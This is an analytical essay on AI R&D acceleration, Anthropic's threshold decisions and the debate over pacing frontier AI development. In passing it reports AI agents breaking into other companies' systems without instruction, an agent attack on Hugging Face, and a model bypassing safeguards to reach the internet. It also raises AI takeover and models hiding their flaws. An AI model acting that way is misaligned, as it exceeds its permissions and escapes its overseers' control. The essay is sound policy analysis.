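METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so the pace may differ on messier work.

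The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up.

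Anyone relying on public information would also have been warned later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the normal rate. The scores of unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend. Even well-informed people were surprised, and one prominent researcher had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

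Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic came to a similar view within days, though on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's account changed in the prospectus for its stock market listing:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
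| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the later one concerned the direction of the whole company.

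Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for evidence that always comes late, but this means nobody outside the company can check the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Other astronomers, by contrast, could check the observations behind the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4.

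Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to halt. The policy lists work the company plans to do, including keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development, ambitious security research, and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. At least one item was already complete. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October Anthropic finished building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of target. For models at this level, the policy also requires outside review of any Risk Report that omits important information. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

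A company can more easily admit that it has reached a threshold when the admission has few consequences. If the old promise to pause had still applied, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to forecast slower progress, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. The best argument I can find for version 3.0 is that milder consequences may lead to more honest warnings. But a warning prevents a catastrophe only if someone acts on it, and the policy lets the company decide whether to act.

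### Would earlier thresholds have stopped us by now?

To check whether people are getting used to danger, Michael Dickens (2025) suggests in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagining the commitments a sensible person would have written in 2020, when today's AI abilities still seemed remote. If AI has since passed the thresholds in those commitments and nobody has paused, Dickens argues, we should do now what we would have promised to do then.

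The argument is appealing because thresholds chosen in advance are less likely to reflect the interests of people who have since built businesses on the technology. But nobody wrote most of these commitments down. Someone who invents them today knows which abilities AI has acquired and can easily pick those as the thresholds. Researchers who studied only collapsed populations made a similar mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

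The thresholds that people acted on or wrote down give a fairer test, and some were too low. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by today's standards, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a reason for Level 3 safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had first considered didn't justify those safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

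Changes like these may reflect learning or convenience. The rule from the first section helps to tell them apart, because people who are learning honestly should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for assistance to state weapons programmes in 2025, and its current rules let expected acceleration count. It also weakened the threshold for self-copying, narrowed its security standard days before applying it, and dropped its most burdensome commitment, the promise to pause.

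A better check is to ask why someone would have chosen a threshold and whether that reason still holds. Models turned out to be able to pass a biology exam without being much help in a laboratory, so high exam scores are a weaker sign of danger than many people once thought. But a person in 2020 could also easily have named an AI system breaking into another company's computers without being told to as a reason to stop, because it would show that developers could not reliably control what they had built. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, and nothing learned since 2020 makes that reason less convincing.

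Developers could make this check much easier by publishing each threshold with the reason for it and the kind of evidence that would justify raising it. If a developer later raises a threshold without that evidence, outsiders will be able to see that it has changed its tolerance for risk.

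## Should AI development slow before a trigger is reached?

An if-then commitment lets a developer keep working at full speed until one of its models reaches a threshold. By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies doubted that slowing only at a threshold would be soon enough. In late July, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

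*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, short of stopping development. People use the word for very different speeds. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who signed the letter, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would like the last steps to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

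### Slow down only as danger nears

With hindsight, Karnofsky still thinks a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, and worse than one at the point Anthropic's original policy implied. He thinks the earlier pause would have prevented a lot of research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Amodei agrees that slowing down in 2023 would have taught researchers little. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In September 2026, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the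 one that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

If AI development is to slow only when necessary, somebody has to judge when that is. The usual proposal relies on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company would have to make this case before deploying a model. If outside auditors found it unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it addressed their concerns.

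Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for a trigger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also doubts that anyone can locate the edge, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. A late halt might also surprise other governments and leave too little time to negotiate with them.

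Some of the danger arises before deployment. A spy can steal a model, or the method for making it, even if the company never releases the model. If only deployment requires a safety case, companies have a reason to keep strong models to themselves, so the public may not realise how capable AI has become.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that immature risk assessment is a problem for every plan, since people who slow down now will still need to know when to speed up again. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters and that safety cases could also stop development for too long. Lifland and colleagues, from the same organisation, say their best guess at the ideal system is a legal limit on risk enforced by independent assessors, but they object that it needs more preparation and is hard to run competently.

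The number in such a limit would also need to be chosen carefully. Their example allows a company to create at most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, but a company that used its full allowance every month would create an 11% risk over a year.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, recommends at least "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that they must. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Building the brakes shortens the response time described earlier, which is worthwhile even for someone who thinks it is too early to use them.

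### Slow down now

Westover thinks the Hugging Face break-in and embarrassing security failures at AI companies already show that continuing at maximum speed isn't safe, and that a government doesn't need a mature science of risk assessment to act on this evidence.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that they can see almost nothing. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared pacing to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After the second, he revised the speed to 85 km/h.

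A car that brakes hard after a one-second reaction needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead is therefore safe at 50 km/h but not at 85, and one who can't see past the bonnet isn't safe at any speed. Similarly, slowing AI development is enough only if it makes the response time shorter than the warning time. The disagreement with Amodei is partly about how far ahead the dangers can be seen.

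Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it, and expects most badly designed rules to do no worse than slow AI down by accident. That expectation is open to challenge. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a software engineer, argues that rules based on speculative harms can protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risks. Such rules could slow safety research without affecting the dangerous work.

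**Lost benefits.** Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As a rough upper estimate of the harm from delay, suppose that safe advanced AI would prevent all of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year, which is absurdly optimistic. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, the same as the expected number from a 0.75% chance of human extinction, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

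The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. If slowing down removed all of that risk, it would be worth up to four years of delay. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify only six months. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these limits rise to 40 years and five years, and giving weight to future generations would justify longer delays still. Lost benefits are therefore a weak objection to a short delay that greatly reduces the risk, but they become a serious one if the delay is long and barely reduces it.

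Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Westover replies that the United States is several months ahead of China, and that much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Lifland and colleagues explain that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

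Suppose American companies pause while a Chinese developer is six months behind. If the developer can keep up its pace without copying them, it will catch up in six months. If half its progress comes from copying, it will need a year. Even a year is much less time than the AI Futures Project wants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If that failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead.

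Carlsmith's worries about such an agreement are harder to answer. Governments can track large numbers of chips, but not ideas for making AI software more efficient. If that efficiency tripled each year, a secret project two years from now would need only a ninth of the computing power it needs today. An international body that decided when development could continue might also hold a dangerous amount of power.

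Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it from a worse position. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* lists the present advantages that Leicht fears losing: several developers are competing, democracies control the supply of chips, and there is little "overhang", meaning unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump. It replies that Leicht treats a pause as drawing a new future at random. Governments could try to preserve those advantages, so a pause does not have to be random, but the overhang is a real problem. If a company's computing power triples while it is forbidden to train, its next model can be a much larger step than usual.

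Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to last forever, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. She compares the fear to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you never get warm again. Her argument addresses the worry that development would never restart better than it addresses Leicht's worry that it would restart badly. Leicht favours preparing to pace development. Slower progress would give defenders and legislators time to react, and might keep a panicked government from simply shutting down a laboratory or two.

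### Waiting periods, compute caps and training delays

Amodei's two essays led Anthropic to give outside evaluators access, delay training and adopt a waiting period. The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period. Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months.

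A simple model shows how a short wait adds up. Suppose that a company's rate of progress is proportional to the ability of the best model its researchers may use, and that ability grows at a rate *g* if they can use each model at once. If they always have to wait for a time τ, the growth rate settles at a lower value *r*, given by

r = g · e^(−rτ).

If ability would otherwise double every six months, an eightfold increase takes 18 months. A 14-day wait for each new model adds about 28 days, and a 60-day wait adds about 109 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because delaying one model also delays the next. It is much shorter than the sum of all the waits because research continues during each one with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

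A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a system in which the company logs every job that runs on its chips, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. In the paper's example, the company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and only 4% for other research, including safety. A 15% cap would cut the capabilities share to less than a quarter of its size and free the difference for customers and safety.

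A cap set at a fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company triples its total computing power every year, it will have as much available for capabilities research about 16 months after the cap takes effect as it had before. A regulator who wanted to slow progress for longer would have to keep lowering the cap.

Leicht warns that companies could easily game such limits, and Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. For example, an experiment on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. To get around this problem, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring a company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Few companies would pass off valuable capabilities research as safety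 research if their rivals could read the results.

Delaying a training run is simpler. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. Amodei stressed that no such incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

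### How much time would these measures buy?

Researchers at the AI Futures Project have estimated the effect of each measure using their model of how AI might speed up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), by two other researchers, runs the same model as far as superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
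| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
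| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The six-week delay slows AI by much less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. When training starts, the company can use what its researchers have learned in the meantime, and the resulting improvement in the new model partly offsets the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the slowdown. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of fixing security problems, which was the delay's main purpose.

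The estimates for waiting periods depend on generous assumptions. For the longer period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day estimates assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. All the estimates assume AI supplies a growing share of the research effort as it improves. If something else limits progress, such as the time experiments take, holding back new models will matter less.

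Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean describe their year as a rough estimate. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers because it follows from how much research each measure does not restrict.

Amodei wanted an extra year or two. As Gould and Bostock point out, a 60-day waiting period would fall far short of that, and the 14 days Anthropic has adopted would provide about a tenth of a year. Only the compute cap reaches the low end of that range. Larsen and Dean expect that even a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

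### Make the evidence arrive sooner

Governments could try to learn about AI's risks faster instead of slowing its development. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. They proposed monitoring harm from models after release, giving legal protection to outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and encouraging companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices.

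Each of these can lengthen the warning time without restricting what anyone builds. Protection for researchers also takes few resources, so it is worth having even if it only occasionally reveals a problem. prof serious similarly argues for investing in the technical ability to detect harm early and intervene quickly, and for letting regulation develop from experience.

Evaluators inside a company can find out more than any published report contains. Under Amodei's plan, they would check the company's training process as well as its finished products. This would matter more as AI development sped up. Leicht asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

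Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic invited its evaluators in, and they can't fine the company. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

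The objection is right about enforcement, but evaluators are useful even without it. A company considering a slowdown needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too, and outside evaluators with good access can tell it. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. He wants the law to require them at every leading company and to let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would supply the penalties that Karpf says are missing.

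Earlier evidence helps only if it leads to action in time. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down with "little setup time". A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that American agencies routinely take 12 to 24 months to write a new rule, and that a single judge can then suspend it. If so, evidence six months earlier would not be enough to prevent the disaster Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months. Congress could act faster in an emergency, but having the legal powers ready beforehand would help.

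### Build defences that need no forecast

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. They expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had already set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By resilience they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure.

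Some measures are worth their cost even if nobody knows when AI will reach a particular threshold and people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Repairing old software protects a hospital from hackers whether they use an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Better surveillance for new diseases helps against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones.

A defence against several hazards can also be worthwhile when a precaution against any one of them is not. Suppose an agency faces five separate hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Preventing any one of them costs 20 and saves only 10 on average, so the agency should not prevent any of them individually. But a measure that costs 20 and halves the damage from all five saves 25 on average, and the agency can adopt it without knowing which hazard will occur.

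The best objection is that some disasters leave nobody able to recover. If an AI system took control from humanity for good, better hospital software would make little difference. Kapoor and his co-authors can reply that a system would first have to get through many ordinary defences, and that strengthening them makes every step harder. How convincing this is depends on how capable AI becomes, and someone who expects it to outwit all human institutions at once will put little faith in those defences.

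Resilience also takes time to build. Leicht worries that defenders will still be recovering from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model when anyone can download an equally capable one. Slower frontier development gives hospitals and software companies longer to prepare, so someone can want to slow AI down without believing that models will ever escape control.

### What divides the camps

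Much of the dispute comes from different estimates of how long the response will take. If the response is to fix known security problems, a few weeks' notice may be enough, as it was for many of the issues Anthropic repaired. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could make a large difference. Lifland expects to need many years and an agreement with China. Someone who accepts Lifland's estimate should start slowing down long before someone who accepts Amodei's, even if they agree about when AI will become dangerous.

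In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces the difference to Amodei's belief that careful work by AI companies can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence. Both expect success with current models, so that success can't settle their disagreement.

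They also disagree about how much more researchers can learn from more capable models. Suppose a month of safety research with next year's models will be worth three months with today's. A pause of fixed length is then worth more next year than now, as long as the chance that the later pause will happen is above one in three. This is the strongest point in favour of the view Karnofsky held in 2023, when the difference was probably much larger than threefold. It is a weaker reason to delay a pause once models are good enough to study and little time is left. More capable models are also more dangerous to experiment on, and may be better at hiding what is wrong with them.

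It is unclear whether a promise to stop later is credible. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the company has already made one promise to pause and withdrawn it before it had to pause. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* gives a chance of under 20% that a leading developer could make a very strong safety case if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years. It also describes any company as unlikely to hold back on its own because it lacked such a case.

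One critic of Karnofsky argued that a short pause in recent years would have been useful mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. Westover makes the same point about the present. A company that slows down now makes a real sacrifice, and rivals and foreign governments learn more from that than from a promise to stop someday. The argument works only if others notice and respond. If they use the time to catch up, the company may be less willing to slow down again.

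The earlier rule for late evidence can account for broken promises. In the running example, with a 5% risk, waiting beats acting now only if the chance of a timely response is above 61%. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of arriving in time, and the people who promised to act on it have a 70% chance of doing so. Waiting would be better if either were the only uncertainty, but together they give a 56% chance of a timely response, so acting now is better.
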